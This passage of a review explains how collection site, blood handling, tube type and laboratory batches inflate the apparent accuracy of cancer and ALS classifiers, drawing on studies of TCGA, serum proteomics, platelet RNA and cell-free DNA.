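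TCGA also holds microscope images of thin, stained tumour slices. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained neural networks to predict the source site from these images, separately for six cancer groups with more than 3,000 patients in all. The average AUC for distinguishing one site from the others ranged from 0.964 in squamous lung cancer to 0.998 in clear cell kidney cancer. Networks given only the patients' recorded clinical characteristics had an average AUC of 0.623, so differences in those characteristics explain little of the result. Standard methods for evening out stain colours reduced the AUC, but it still averaged over 0.85 with every method in every cancer.

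*Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E*, a 2022 review, describes work by Dehkharghanian and colleagues in which models trained on TCGA for other purposes could still predict which site an image came from.

Howard and colleagues then measured how much this inflates accuracy by comparing ordinary cross-validation with cross-validation grouped by site, which they call preserved-site cross-validation. Assigning whole sites at random can leave the folds badly unbalanced. Suppose four hospitals have 30, 10, 25 and 15 patients with a mutation, and 10, 30, 15 and 25 without it. Pairing the first hospital with the second and the third with the fourth gives two folds, each with 40 patients who have the mutation and 40 who don't. Pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives one fold with 55 patients who have the mutation and 25 who don't, and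 another with 25 who have it and 55 who don't. The team used quadratic programming, a standard optimisation technique, to assign sites so that the folds were as balanced as possible.

They tested 58 features of patients and tumours, from age and survival to individual mutations. The AUC was on average 0.069 lower when training and test images came from different sites. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict in ordinary cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUC in preserved-site cross-validation, and 20 could no longer be predicted. In breast cancer, the AUC for genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to chance. The AUC fell much less for features with a clear visible basis, and it barely changed for oestrogen receptor status in breast cancer. This matches the earlier calculation, which showed that a batch shortcut did the most harm when the disease signal was weak.

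The University of Chicago was the only site in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry, so its images could be used to test whether networks relied on site as a shortcut for ancestry. Networks trained with images from that site were more likely to misclassify its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry than networks trained without those images. The test adds modest support because only three such patients were available.

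The lower scores in preserved-site cross-validation may also have other causes. Howard and colleagues could not balance the folds well for seven of the 58 features, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer sites contributed. They also caution that the method can hide a true biological association if it occurs at only one site.

The image results cannot be used to estimate how strong the site signature is in molecular data. Howard and colleagues attribute much of the image signature to staining, which does not affect RNA measurements, and sequencing plates do not affect images. Both kinds of data are affected by differences between hospitals in their patients and in how they handle fresh tissue. In both, a classifier is likely to use a site signature if it improves performance during training.

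### Holding out source sites in expression data

Chowdhury and Kamal (2026), in *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection*, tested an expression classifier in a similar way. They assembled 10,469 TCGA tumours of 33 types, set aside 2,095 as a locked test set and used the other 8,374 for development. The development tumours came from 672 source site codes, each of which supplied a single cancer type, so the code alone would have been enough to identify the type. Published studies of TCGA cancer-type classifiers usually report accuracy from random splits.

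Chowdhury and Kamal's main classifier was a logistic regression on 1,000 genes. To select the genes, they first removed those with very low expression and those whose expression tracked sample quality. They then kept 3,000 genes that differed between cancer types and ranked them with Boruta, a method that keeps genes that are more useful to a random forest than randomly shuffled data. They repeated the whole selection procedure inside every training set, in both the ordinary and the grouped cross-validation, to avoid the selection error described earlier.

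Balanced accuracy fell from 0.947 with random splits to 0.920 when all tumours with the same code were kept in the same fold. This drop of 0.027 was moderate by thresholds the authors set before seeing the results (0.01 to 0.03 was moderate, and anything larger was substantial). The drop was similar (0.029) for LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, and slightly larger (about 0.032) for both classifiers when they used only 100 genes.

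| | Random splits | Splits by source site code |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, all types | 0.947 | 0.920 |
| Colon cancers identified | 85% | 58% |
| Rectal cancers identified | 68% | 33% |
| Balanced accuracy without colon, rectal and acute myeloid leukaemia | 0.957 | 0.950 |

Most of the drop in balanced accuracy came from colon and rectal cancer, with losses of 27 and 35 percentage points. Averaged over the 32 testable types, these losses account for 0.019 of the overall drop of 0.026. This suggests a share of about three quarters, although the authors write that the two cancers account for almost all of the drop. No other testable type changed by as much as five percentage points. The leukaemia samples all came from one code, so no grouped test was possible for them. With colon cancer, rectal cancer and leukaemia excluded, the drop was 0.008 before rounding, but the authors chose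 that comparison after seeing the results and label it exploratory.

The concentration in these two types makes biological sense. TCGA's study of colorectal cancer found that colon and rectal tumours could not be told apart at the molecular level except by location. No code in the development set supplied both, so the collection was the easiest way to distinguish them. Average recall for the two types (the share of each correctly identified) was 77% with random splits and 46% with grouped splits, slightly below the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each colorectal tumour. Most of the classifier's ability to separate colon from rectum apparently did not carry over to new collections.

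### Unequal collections

Lost training data could also explain part of the drop, as Chowdhury and Kamal accept. One of the 13 rectal codes supplied 44% of the rectal tumours in the development set. When that code was in the test fold, at most 56% of the rectal tumours remained for training, compared with 80% in an ordinary five-fold split. Chowdhury and Kamal also note that one code supplied 90% of the adrenocortical carcinomas, tumours of the adrenal gland, and that the classifier identified 95% of these tumours under both kinds of split.

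The adrenal comparison is weaker than it looks, because a tumour from a distinctive organ may be easy to recognise after only a few examples, whereas a classifier separating two nearly identical cancers may need all the available data.

The size of the rectal loss is better evidence against a shortage of data as the only explanation. If the classifier had missed every rectal tumour from the large code and still identified 68% of the others, it would have identified 38% overall, but it identified only 33%. This calculation assumes that tumours from the large code were no easier to identify than the others under random splits, which may be wrong. A shortage of rectal tumours also does not easily explain the fall in colon recall, because a classifier trained on fewer rectal examples would usually predict "colon" more often. Removing the same number of rectal tumours at random, regardless of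 source, would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Chowdhury and Kamal do not report such a test.

### Codes, hospitals and plates

TCGA issued source site codes by institution and study, so a hospital that supplied both colon and rectal tumours would have two codes. Keeping each code in one fold could therefore still split that hospital across folds. Some hospitals plausibly supplied both, since the Genomic Data Commons' *Enrollment* form, which source sites completed for each accepted patient, covers colon and rectum together.

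If the colon code is in the test fold and the rectal code is in the training set, the classifier can learn the hospital's signature as a sign of rectal cancer and then tend to misclassify the hospital's colon tumours as rectal. This could help explain why the average for the two cancers fell below 50%, and it would make the grouped test harder than a test on a hospital absent from the training set. For most other cancers, the biological signal is probably strong enough to override a misleading signature. Grouping by institution instead of by code would show how much this affects the results.

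Plates may bias the result in the other direction. Tumours of one type from different hospitals can share a plate, so a grouped split by source site may put samples from that plate in both the training and test sets. Both sets also share the same core resources and sequencing centres. A score of 0.920 may therefore still overestimate performance on tumours collected and sequenced by another project. Grouping by plate as well as site would be a stricter test, but it would leave few independent groups for the rarer cancers and none for those on a single plate.

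Chowdhury and Kamal tested one classifier outside TCGA, on 3,273 breast tumours from the Swedish SCAN-B project. They had trained it on 797 TCGA breast tumours to identify five molecular subtypes. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.855 with 50 selected genes, compared with 0.876 for the 50 genes that define the subtypes. Before applying the classifier, they put each gene on a common scale separately within each cohort, which removes simple shifts between the two projects. The breast subtypes are biologically distinct, so the result is encouraging for tasks with a strong signal, but this evaluation does not test the classifier of 33 cancer types on new data.

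## Protein and platelet RNA classifiers in blood

Batch shortcuts are a particular danger in blood tests for early disease, where the signal is weak. Blood also keeps changing after it is drawn, as its cells react to the tube, the temperature and the wait before processing. The best-documented cases involve serum proteins, platelet RNA and, more recently, panels of thousands of plasma proteins.

### The serum test for ovarian cancer

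In 2002, Petricoin and colleagues, in a joint programme of the US National Cancer Institute and the Food and Drug Administration, reported in *The Lancet* that protein patterns in serum could be used to detect ovarian cancer. According to a later review, *Advances in Proteomic Technologies and Its Contribution to the Field of Cancer*, the reported sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) and specificity (the share of cancer-free women correctly classified) were both about 100%, even in early-stage disease. The *Lancet* paper drew wide media coverage and a few thousand citations.

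The group used SELDI, a form of mass spectrometry. A chip with a treated surface captures some of the proteins in a drop of serum, a laser releases them, and the instrument times their flight to a detector. The resulting spectrum gives the signal intensity at thousands of mass-to-charge ratios (m/z). For a molecule with a single charge, m/z is roughly its mass in hydrogen atoms. A classifier can use the intensity at each m/z as a feature.

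Petricoin's group posted its raw spectra online, followed by two more datasets. It produced the second by running the original serum samples on a different type of chip, and the third by running new samples on that same type. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) report in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* that two groups, including their own, independently noticed that just two m/z values, 2.79 and 245.2, perfectly separated the cancers from the controls in the third dataset.

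A singly charged particle with an m/z of 2.79 would be lighter than a helium atom, so the signal there cannot have come from a protein and almost certainly came from the instrument or the chip. Baggerly and colleagues reason that if processing differed enough between cancers and controls to show up at 2.79, the difference probably affected the rest of the spectrum too.

Another team had seemed to confirm the test by choosing 18 m/z values that separated cancers from controls in the second dataset and showing that the same values perfectly separated the third. But Baggerly and colleagues report that 18 values picked at random did almost as well, so the result was weak evidence for those particular values. A real marker of ovarian cancer should also have kept its direction, but 13 of the 18 values were higher in cancers in one dataset and higher in controls in the other.

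The clearest evidence came from newer spectra that Petricoin's group had made on a higher-resolution instrument. The laboratory had run all the control samples before all the cancer samples, so diagnosis was completely confounded with run order. A machine breakdown affected mainly the later spectra. One peak was high in the healthy women and in only the half of the cancer patients who came first in the file order.

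Petricoin's group replied in a 2004 commentary subtitled "Producers and Consumers in the Era of Correlative Science". The group argued that nobody should read much into signals below the calibrated range, that it had randomly mixed cases and controls on the chips, and that low-mass signals might reflect biology that researchers did not yet understand. It also wanted the producers of data to have more say when others publish reanalyses. Baggerly and colleagues agree that signals below the calibrated range are unsuitable for diagnosis, but they had used them as a negative test, to see how well a classifier did where it should find nothing. They also point out that by December 2004 the group had stated on its website that it had not randomised the samples in the third dataset.

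The group replied that the run order was "explicitly planned into the study" and that they had never claimed otherwise. This answers a charge of carelessness, but the effects of cancer and run order still cannot be separated. The reanalyses do not rule out a signal of ovarian cancer in serum proteins. Baggerly and colleagues blame the experimental design, not the technology, and think careful design would avoid the problem. Other SELDI studies had similar trouble. *Serum diagnosis of diffuse large B-cell lymphomas* notes that, for the same cancer, the peaks that separated patients from controls differed between research groups and even within one group.

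### How handling changes a blood sample

Run order affects samples in the laboratory, but many differences between samples arise earlier. A pre-analytical variable is anything done to a sample before measurement. The first is whether the blood is allowed to clot. Serum is the liquid left after clotting, which uses up fibrinogen and other clotting proteins, as the review *Proteomic Biomarkers in VTE* explains. Plasma comes from blood treated with an additive that prevents clotting. If the patient samples were serum and the control samples were plasma, a classifier could separate the two groups by fibrinogen alone.

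The additive in the collection tube also affects protein measurements. EDTA binds the calcium that clotting requires, while heparin blocks clotting enzymes, and the two leave different mixtures of proteins in the plasma. Citrate gives lower median protein concentrations than EDTA, and some proteins are detectable only in EDTA plasma. Relative protein levels still correlate well between citrate and EDTA plasma, so a difference in tubes does not necessarily destroy the disease signal.

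Blood cells can also contaminate plasma. A weak spin in the centrifuge leaves platelets behind, and red cells that burst (haemolysis) release haemoglobin and other proteins. Korff, Müller-Reif and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-analytical drivers of bias in bead-enriched plasma proteomics*, measured the effect by adding known numbers of cells to almost cell-free plasma. They prepared each mixture for mass spectrometry in five ways. Three of these use beads to concentrate rare proteins, which are otherwise hard to detect because about twenty proteins make up 99% of the protein in plasma.

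The bead methods concentrated the contamination as well. Even with 100,000 platelets per microlitre, fewer than in normal blood, one bead method detected more than 4,500 proteins. Just 140 white cells per microlitre affected all three. With untreated plasma, it took a million platelets per microlitre to roughly double the number of proteins detected, to 2,100. Precipitation with perchloric acid gave nearly the same number of proteins however many red cells the team added, though platelets still affected the result.

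Korff and colleagues also identified marker proteins for each kind of contamination, such as haemoglobin for red cells, thrombospondin-1 for platelets and histones for white cells. Researchers can divide the summed signal of these markers by the signal of all other proteins to get a contamination index, then compare it between cases and controls. Members of the same team had earlier estimated that such quality problems may affect about half of published plasma proteomics studies. The effect sizes in these experiments apply to mass spectrometry and may be quite different for tests that detect proteins with antibodies.

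### Platelet RNA and breast cancer

Platelet RNA classifiers use the platelets themselves as the sample. Platelets are small cell fragments that help blood to clot. They have no nucleus but do contain RNA, and researchers have proposed that tumours alter it, partly because platelets take up RNA from the tumour. An early classifier, from 2015, detected cancer with 96% accuracy and identified which of six tumour types was present with 71% accuracy. A later one for lung cancer was 88% accurate in late-stage disease and 81% accurate in early-stage disease. Both teams tested their classifiers on samples held back from their own collections.

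*Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection*, the paper mentioned at the start of this reference, followed the same published protocol. Six hospitals in the Netherlands, Austria and the United States collected blood from 266 women with breast cancer and 212 women without it. One laboratory in Amsterdam extracted and sequenced all the RNA, which removed one possible source of batch effects. The team trained two classifiers on 71% of the women: the support vector machine from the protocol, with 1,749 features, and an elastic net, a relative of the lasso, with 963. On the other 29%, both had an AUC of 0.85.

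However, most controls came from VU University Medical Center in Amsterdam, while cases came disproportionately from the Netherlands Cancer Institute and Massachusetts General Hospital. On average, hospital accounted for 19% of the variance in a gene's expression and case-control status for 14%, but these figures are approximate because hospital and case-control status were correlated.

Samples from the three largest contributors differed most consistently in genes involved in platelet activation, the response that prepares platelets to form a clot. The difference also appeared when the team compared only controls, or only cases, from different hospitals, so breast cancer could not explain it. A likely cause is the wait before processing, because platelets become more active the longer they stand. The protocol allowed up to 48 hours. The Netherlands Cancer Institute usually processed its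 samples within 2 to 6 hours and VU University Medical Center within 12 to 24. The two also used different tube sizes. The team could not test the explanation directly because some hospitals had not recorded exact times.

The protocol's own batch correction method, RUV, removes unwanted variation only if it is unrelated to case-control status, so it left much of the hospital effect in place, and the elastic net had an AUC of 0.80. ComBat removed the visible clustering by hospital, but the AUC fell to 0.59. The study's conclusion was that ComBat had also removed biological signal. Some of the lost performance probably didn't come from biology, though, because the two versions had about the same AUC on later samples (0.62 with RUV and 0.63 with ComBat).

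Those later samples came from 37 cases and 36 controls at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, which collected them between 2017 and 2019, after the main study. The laboratory staff did not know who had cancer, and an independent third party matched the predictions to the diagnoses. The two original classifiers performed near chance, with AUCs of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.69) and 0.54 (0.40 to 0.68). Both intervals lie entirely below those from internal validation, so the small number of women cannot explain the drop. The new group had fewer advanced cancers, but that cannot explain the drop either, because the AUC in internal validation was 0.81 for early-stage cancer alone.

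The team also trained an elastic net on samples from the Netherlands Cancer Institute alone. It had an AUC of 0.65 on samples from two other hospitals, where it labelled all 100 cases correctly but called 146 of the 149 controls cancer. This was a poor test of transfer because hospital and diagnosis were again almost completely confounded, with 94 of the cases coming from Boston and all the controls from VU University Medical Center.

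In a fairer test, on the later samples from its own hospital, the same classifier reached 0.62 and detected only 27% of the cancers. Platelet activation genes were less active in these samples than in the earlier ones from the same institute. The authors suggest that each new batch is in effect a new distribution. The result would be similar if platelets carried little trace of early breast cancer, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

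The failure makes the accuracy of the earlier classifiers uncertain, but it does not directly refute them, since they were developed for other cancers and with more late-stage patients. Hospital of origin was also unevenly distributed in the training data for the lung cancer classifier, though less so than in the breast cancer study. The breast cancer team recommends thoroughly revising the protocol, including taking cases and controls from the same hospital and recording processing times in detail.

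A review from around the time of the failed validation, *A narrative review for platelets and their RNAs in cancers*, describes research expanding from messenger RNA to several other kinds. More recently, *The impact of leukocyte‐associated RNA retention on platelet RNA‐based cancer detection* examined sample quality, using 132 genes to estimate how much white-cell RNA remained in each of 2,351 publicly available platelet samples. The researchers treated the place of blood collection as a possible confounder and balanced it between samples with high and low estimates. The breast cancer team had also checked for white-cell contamination but found no link between it and misclassified samples.

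### Blood tubes in a protein test for ALS

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles and usually kills within two to four years of the first symptoms. Diagnosis often takes 6 to 18 months, partly because other neurological diseases can look similar. In *A plasma proteomics-based candidate biomarker panel predictive of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2025), Chia, Moaddel and colleagues therefore looked for a blood test. They measured nearly 3,000 plasma proteins in 231 ALS patients and 384 controls, including 170 controls with other neurological diseases. They used Olink, a technology that detects each protein with a pair of DNA-tagged antibodies.

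The team randomly assigned 80% of the samples to a training set, in which 33 proteins differed between patients and controls. Its final classifier, a random forest, used 17 of these proteins together with age, sex and the type of blood tube. The AUC was 0.962 on the remaining 20%, 0.998 on 46 samples that the team had withheld because they lacked genetic data, and 0.991 on data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

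The model included tube type because the Italian clinics had mainly used heparin and the American ones EDTA. A classifier given the tube type can adjust each protein for it, but can also use the tube type as evidence about the diagnosis. Kornilov (2025), in *Confounding by geography and anticoagulant compromises proposed ALS diagnostic model and biomarkers*, a reanalysis that has not been peer reviewed, counted how the tube types were distributed in the public data.

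| Group | EDTA tubes | Heparin tubes |
|---|---|---|
| ALS | 40 | 223 |
| Healthy controls | 67 | 180 |
| Other neurological diseases | 194 | 0 |

From these counts, we can calculate that a rule calling every heparin sample ALS has an AUC of only 0.56 against the healthy controls, but 0.92 against the patients with other neurological diseases. The shortcut is therefore strongest in the comparison that matters most to a neurologist. Chia and colleagues matched the training and test sets by tube type, so the association between tube type and diagnosis was present in both.

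Kornilov showed that the type of collection tube can be predicted from the proteins almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. Among healthy controls, 34% of the proteins differed between the two types of tube. Country, laboratory plates and storage also varied with the tube type, so the differences may not all come from the tube's additive. He then trained his own random forests on different parts of the data.

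| Training samples | Test samples | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries | Both countries, random folds | 0.951 |
| Italy | Italy, random folds | 0.961 |
| United States | United States, random folds | 0.922 |
| Italy | United States | 0.813 |
| United States | Italy | 0.736 |

The last two rows show a serious loss of accuracy between countries. Kornilov concludes that the published model's high performance probably came more from differences in tube type than from the disease. His own results within Italy are evidence against so strong a conclusion. All the samples that he classed as Italian were in heparin tubes, so tube type could not have helped, yet the AUC was slightly higher than in the pooled data. The American result is harder to interpret because the ALS patients came from the National Institutes of Health and the healthy controls from other collections.

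The two transfer tests also changed the task. The Italian data include no patients with other neurological diseases, so a model trained on them had no examples of the kind of patient that made up most of the American controls. The model trained on American data had only 40 ALS patients in its training set. It detected 1.8% of the Italian ALS patients, partly because its cut-off was misplaced.

Neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release, separates ALS patients from controls in both the Italian and American samples, but a cut-off suited to one country would be wrong for the other. Olink reports protein levels on a logarithmic scale on which one unit means a doubling. ALS raised this protein by 2.5 units in the Italian samples and 2.3 in the American ones, but healthy Americans had levels 0.96 units higher than healthy Italians, nearly double.

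Kornilov also reports that only 27% of the proteins that were significant in the pooled data were significant in both countries. This percentage does not apply to Chia and colleagues' list of 33 proteins, because they adjusted for tube type and his pooled analysis did not. He found 22 proteins that changed consistently in both countries, and the ten strongest are all on their list. He says he contacted the original authors and received no reply, though part of this period fell during a US government shutdown that affected staff at the National Institutes of Health.

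### ALS proteins in other cohorts

The UK Biobank result is better evidence for the ALS classifier than Kornilov allows. He argues that the British samples were probably all in EDTA tubes, which would make it easy for the model to rule out ALS in the healthy controls. But a tube type shared by everyone can't help the model rank patients above controls. He also argues that the very large number of controls inflates the AUC, but the AUC does not depend on the number of controls.

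The result rests on only 13 patients, of whom the classifier detected about ten, judging by its balanced accuracy. Chia and colleagues also chose their final model partly by its performance on the UK Biobank and the other two test sets, which makes all three scores somewhat optimistic. The 46 withheld samples are a weak external test because they came from the same project and laboratory. The classifier also wrongly identified ALS in 22 (6%) of 355 people in the UK Biobank with nerve or muscle diseases that can resemble it, compared with less than 1% of the controls in the three test sets combined.

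Some findings for individual proteins have been replicated elsewhere. *Protein Biomarkers in Risk and Prognosis of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports Olink measurements from 198 patients and 125 matched controls. Neurofilament light chain was the most robust marker, and EDA2R, another protein on Chia and colleagues' list, also stood out in plasma. A model that predicted ALS risk from such proteins had an AUC of 0.72 in the UK Biobank, far below 0.991. The figures are hard to compare because predicting a future illness is more difficult than recognising a current one.

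*Redefining ALS* used SomaScan, which captures proteins with short strands of DNA instead of antibodies. The study measured 6,381 proteins in blood from 4,567 people, 172 of whom later developed ALS. It made comparisons within each collection centre, so a fixed difference between centres could not create an association. Over 5 to 20 years of follow-up, five proteins predicted the disease. Two of them, CA3 and KLHL41, were also higher in Chia and colleagues' patients. This overlap supports the link between those two proteins and ALS, but not the accuracy of the classifier as a whole.

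In *Longitudinal plasma proteomics predict phenoconversion to clinically manifest ALS*, Ran, Wuu and colleagues (2026) have since used blood samples taken over time to predict when ALS will appear. A trade report on a panel with the same aim, Clinical Research News' *Blood Biomarker Panel May Enable Earlier ALS Prevention Trials* (2026), describes the findings as exploratory and in need of more validation before trials or clinics can use the panel.

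Much larger collections can have the same problem. The Global Neurodegeneration Proteomics Consortium pooled SomaScan data from more than 35,000 samples of blood and other fluids. *Reanalysis of Global Neurodegeneration Proteomics Consortium Data*, a conference abstract by Boyle, Paumier and colleagues (2026), re-examined the consortium's blood samples from people with Parkinson's disease. They excluded proteins that tracked the mix of cell types, standardised each protein against the healthy controls and adjusted for the main patterns of variation. The number of significant markers fell from 2,251 to 28.

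Some of the lost markers may have been real, since adjusting for the main patterns of variation can also remove effects of disease. The agreement between cohorts is more informative. Significant markers changed in opposite directions in different cohorts 38% of the time in the original analysis and 1% of the time in the new one. Stronger markers would agree more often in any case, but the 38% rate suggests that many of the original associations reflected how individual centres recruited people or handled their blood.

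## Sample handling and collection site in cell-free DNA tests for cancer

Cell-free DNA tests for cancer use blood samples, as protein and platelet tests do, and share many of their problems. Researchers hope to use cell-free DNA tests for screening, where most tumours are at an early stage and contribute very little of the DNA in the plasma. Differences in how two clinics handle blood can easily affect the measurements more than the tumour does.

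### Fragments and their features

Most cell-free DNA comes from dying blood cells. Cells wrap their DNA around protein spools called nucleosomes, and a typical fragment is about 167 base pairs (letters of the genetic code) long, roughly the length wrapped around one nucleosome plus a short linker. Enzymes cut DNA more easily between nucleosomes than on them, so the fragments carry traces of how the original cell packed its DNA.

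Classifiers use several features of these fragments. Fragment length is informative because tumour DNA tends to come in shorter pieces. Coverage, the number of fragments from each region of the genome, changes when tumour cells have gained or lost stretches of chromosome. End motifs, the few letters at the end of each fragment, depend on which enzymes cut the DNA, because each enzyme prefers certain sequences. The mix of motifs changes in people with cancer. Methylation differs between tissues, so it can suggest which organ a fragment came from.

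*Machine learning enables detection of early-stage colorectal cancer by whole-genome sequencing* cites estimates that tumours supply at least 5–10% of cell-free DNA in late-stage disease, but only 0.01–1%, or even less, in early-stage disease. If the share is 1% and the tumour cells have three copies of a region instead of the usual two, the fragment count for that region rises by only 0.5%. A laboratory method that recovered 1% fewer fragments from the same region would more than cancel the rise.

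### From the vein to the sequencer

White blood cells start to die soon after blood is drawn, and they release their DNA when they burst. A millilitre of plasma normally contains 5–10 nanograms of cell-free DNA, and a human cell contains about 6.6 picograms of DNA, so about 760 burst cells would add another 5 nanograms. That is roughly one in 10,000 of the white cells in the blood that yields a millilitre of plasma. Most of the added DNA is in long pieces, which the usual sequencers largely miss, but any shorter pieces dilute the tumour DNA.

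Some collection tubes contain a preservative that keeps the cells intact. Van der Pol, Moldovan and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of pre-analytical and physiological variables on cell-free DNA fragmentation*, compared different preservative tubes and delays before processing. Neither changed the fragment lengths, but both could change the pattern of fragments along the genome and the sequences at their ends. Among 63 people, age, body mass index, medication and chronic illness had little effect on these features, while sex had some effect.

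The table lists the main steps after the blood draw and the features that each can change.

| Step | What may differ between laboratories | Likely effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Tube and delay | Preservative, hours before processing | White-cell DNA, coverage, end motifs |
| Centrifugation | One spin or two | Less white-cell DNA after two spins |
| Storage | Temperature, time, thawing | Possible breakdown of the DNA |
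| Extraction | Kit | Share of short fragments |
| Library preparation | Enzymes and adapters | Coverage, end motifs |
| Sequencing | Machine | Coverage, fragments assigned to the wrong person |
| Software | Trimming, alignment, definition of length | Fragment length, end motifs |

Extraction kits can imitate a tumour by favouring short fragments. *Measurement Biases Distort Cell-Free DNA Fragmentation Profiles* describes the measured length profile as the true profile multiplied by the yield of each laboratory step at each length:

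measured share ∝ true share × extraction yield × library yield × sequencing yield

If 20% of the fragments in a sample are short, a kit that recovers half of the fragments of every length leaves that share at 20%. A kit that recovers 60% of the short fragments and 40% of the long ones raises it to 27%, which is the direction of change expected from cancer.

Library preparation attaches adapters, short pieces of known DNA, to the fragments so the sequencing machine can read them. The laboratory then usually copies the fragments many times, because plasma contains little DNA. The copying enzymes work less well on fragments with very many or very few Gs and Cs, which distorts coverage. *GCfix*, a paper on correcting this GC bias, lists the tube, the processing time, the library kit and the sequencing technology among the factors that influence it.

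In *A standardized framework for robust fragmentomic feature extraction from cell-free DNA sequencing*, Wang, Mennea and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the library kit. They took plasma from ten healthy donors, extracted the DNA with one kit, prepared it with nine library kits and sequenced everything on the same model of machine. End motifs clustered strongly by library kit, but fragment lengths clustered only slightly. One kit yielded 4.4 times the typical share of mitochondrial fragments. Other researchers have reported a raised share of these fragments in cancer, so a classifier could wrongly label healthy samples prepared with that kit as cancerous.

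Fragment length was less robust in *DAGIP* (Passemiers, Tuveri and colleagues, 2025), where healthy samples prepared with an enzymatic methylation kit had clearly more short fragments than healthy samples prepared with a standard kit. Wang and colleagues had included the same type of methylation kit, but they sequenced the DNA before the enzymatic conversion that reveals methylation. The conversion may explain the different findings, although the two groups in *DAGIP* also contained different people.

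Differences in software can create artefacts even when the laboratory work is identical. If a fragment is shorter than the read length, the sequencer reads into the adapter, and some programs then miscalculate the fragment's length. In Wang and colleagues' data, software settings affected fragment lengths more than the library kit did. Researchers who compare their own patients with published controls should therefore reprocess both sets from the raw reads. Reprocessing doesn't remove the laboratory effects, however. Wang and colleagues still saw batch effects among 430 healthy samples from seven studies after putting most of the studies through one pipeline.

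Passemiers and colleagues compared the effect of the library kit with the differences between people. A laboratory prepared samples from 66 pregnant women twice, once with each of two kits. The team then tried to pair each woman's two coverage profiles by finding profiles that were each other's closest match across the kits. This worked for only 13 of the 66 women, because the change of kit had largely obscured the differences between them.

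Shared procedures, such as those in the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Biospecimen Evidence-Based Practices (BEBP)* (2024), can make new collections more uniform, but they cannot change how the frozen samples that many studies use were collected.

### Why cases and controls come from different places

Ideally, researchers would develop a screening test on people who attend screening, but few of those people have cancer. If one person in 200 has the disease, finding 500 cases means taking blood from about 100,000 people. Cancer clinics can supply 500 patients much sooner, but they see few healthy people, so researchers get controls from screening programmes, biobanks or companies that sell samples. Cases and controls may then differ in age and sex, and their blood may be collected in different tubes, processed after different delays and stored in different freezers.

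In *Bridging the Generalization Gap*, Liu, Kannan and colleagues (2018) describe this problem from their work at Freenome, which develops blood tests for cancer. Their samples came from academic institutions and sample collection companies. They say that balancing cases and controls is often infeasible because suitable samples are hard to obtain, laboratories process samples in batches, and nobody knows every possible confounder in advance.

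A laboratory can keep its own batch effects unrelated to the diagnosis by processing cases and controls together in random order, but it cannot fully correct for differences that arose at the clinic or the biobank.

### Five ways of splitting a colorectal cancer study

*Machine learning enables detection of early-stage colorectal cancer by whole-genome sequencing*, by a Freenome team, shows how much sample handling and collection site can matter. The team obtained plasma from 546 patients with colorectal cancer and 271 controls, through institutions and commercial biobanks in the United States, Germany and Scotland. Most of the cancers (80%) were stage I or II. The median age was 71 for patients and 60 for controls, and women made up 48% of patients and 67% of controls.

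The team sequenced the DNA, counted the fragments from each protein-coding gene and adjusted the counts for GC bias. It then trained a support vector machine and tested it with five kinds of cross-validation. The first used random folds. The second kept people of similar age in the same fold, and the third did the same for processing batches. The fourth arranged samples by processing date. The fifth kept batches together and discarded samples to balance the institutions. The team also trained models on the possible confounders alone.

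| Folds | AUC of the confounder alone, random folds | AUC of the DNA classifier (95% interval) | Cancers detected at 85% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | 85% |
| By age group | 0.71 | 0.91 (0.89–0.94) | 79% |
| By processing batch | 0.72 | 0.91 (0.88–0.94) | 85% |
| By processing date | 0.69 | 0.90 (0.83–0.94) | 73% |
| By batch, balanced by institution | 0.87 | 0.83 (0.79–0.86) | 71% |

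Holding out processing batches hardly changed the AUC, but this did not rule out batch effects. The same institutions could supply samples to many batches, so the classifier could still use institution as a shortcut. Only balancing the institutions clearly lowered the AUC, to 0.83.

The team attributes at least part of the drop to smaller training sets. Balancing left an average of 264 training samples per fold, compared with 654 in the random and batch folds. When the team reduced the training data in random folds to similar sizes, the classifier detected fewer cancers there too. The team had also chosen the support vector machine by its performance in random folds, which may favour methods that exploit differences between institutions, so another method might have done better in the balanced folds.

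The balanced test did not hold out whole institutions either. Its score of 0.83 estimates how well the classifier works when institution is only weakly related to diagnosis, and the classifier could do worse at a hospital that was not in its training data. The team acknowledges that each scheme controls for a known confounder but none controls for all of them at once, and that an independent test set is ultimately necessary.

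It is also unclear what the classifier detected. The team used ichorCNA, a program that analyses gains and losses of chromosome segments, to estimate the tumour's share of the DNA in each sample. This estimate alone predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.67, well below the classifier's AUC in any of the five tests. The team suggests that the classifier may also have used signals from elsewhere in the body, such as changes in immune cells. That is plausible, since ichorCNA cannot detect tumour shares below about 0.8%. But differences in age, sex or blood handling that the balancing did not remove could also explain some of the gap.

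### Confounding created on purpose

Liu and colleagues then deliberately created confounding to measure its effect. They used 520 cancer samples, mainly early colorectal cancers, and 214 healthy ones, with fragment counts for 61,775 regions of the genome. In one experiment, they chose training samples so that diagnosis correlated with the level of GC bias. In another, the training cases were mostly women and the training controls mostly men. They tested each classifier on all the held-out samples and on a subset with the same confounding as the training set. Testing on the subset imitates ordinary cross-validation on a confounded dataset.

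| Confounder and method (logistic regression) | AUC, confounded subset | AUC, all held-out samples |
|---|---|---|
| GC bias, no correction | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| GC bias, standard GC correction | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GC bias, ONION | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Sex, no correction | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Sex, sex chromosomes removed | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Sex, ONION | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The uncorrected classifiers looked near-perfect on the confounded subset but were much worse on the full set of held-out samples. In both experiments, anyone who had only the confounded subset would have wrongly preferred the uncorrected model.

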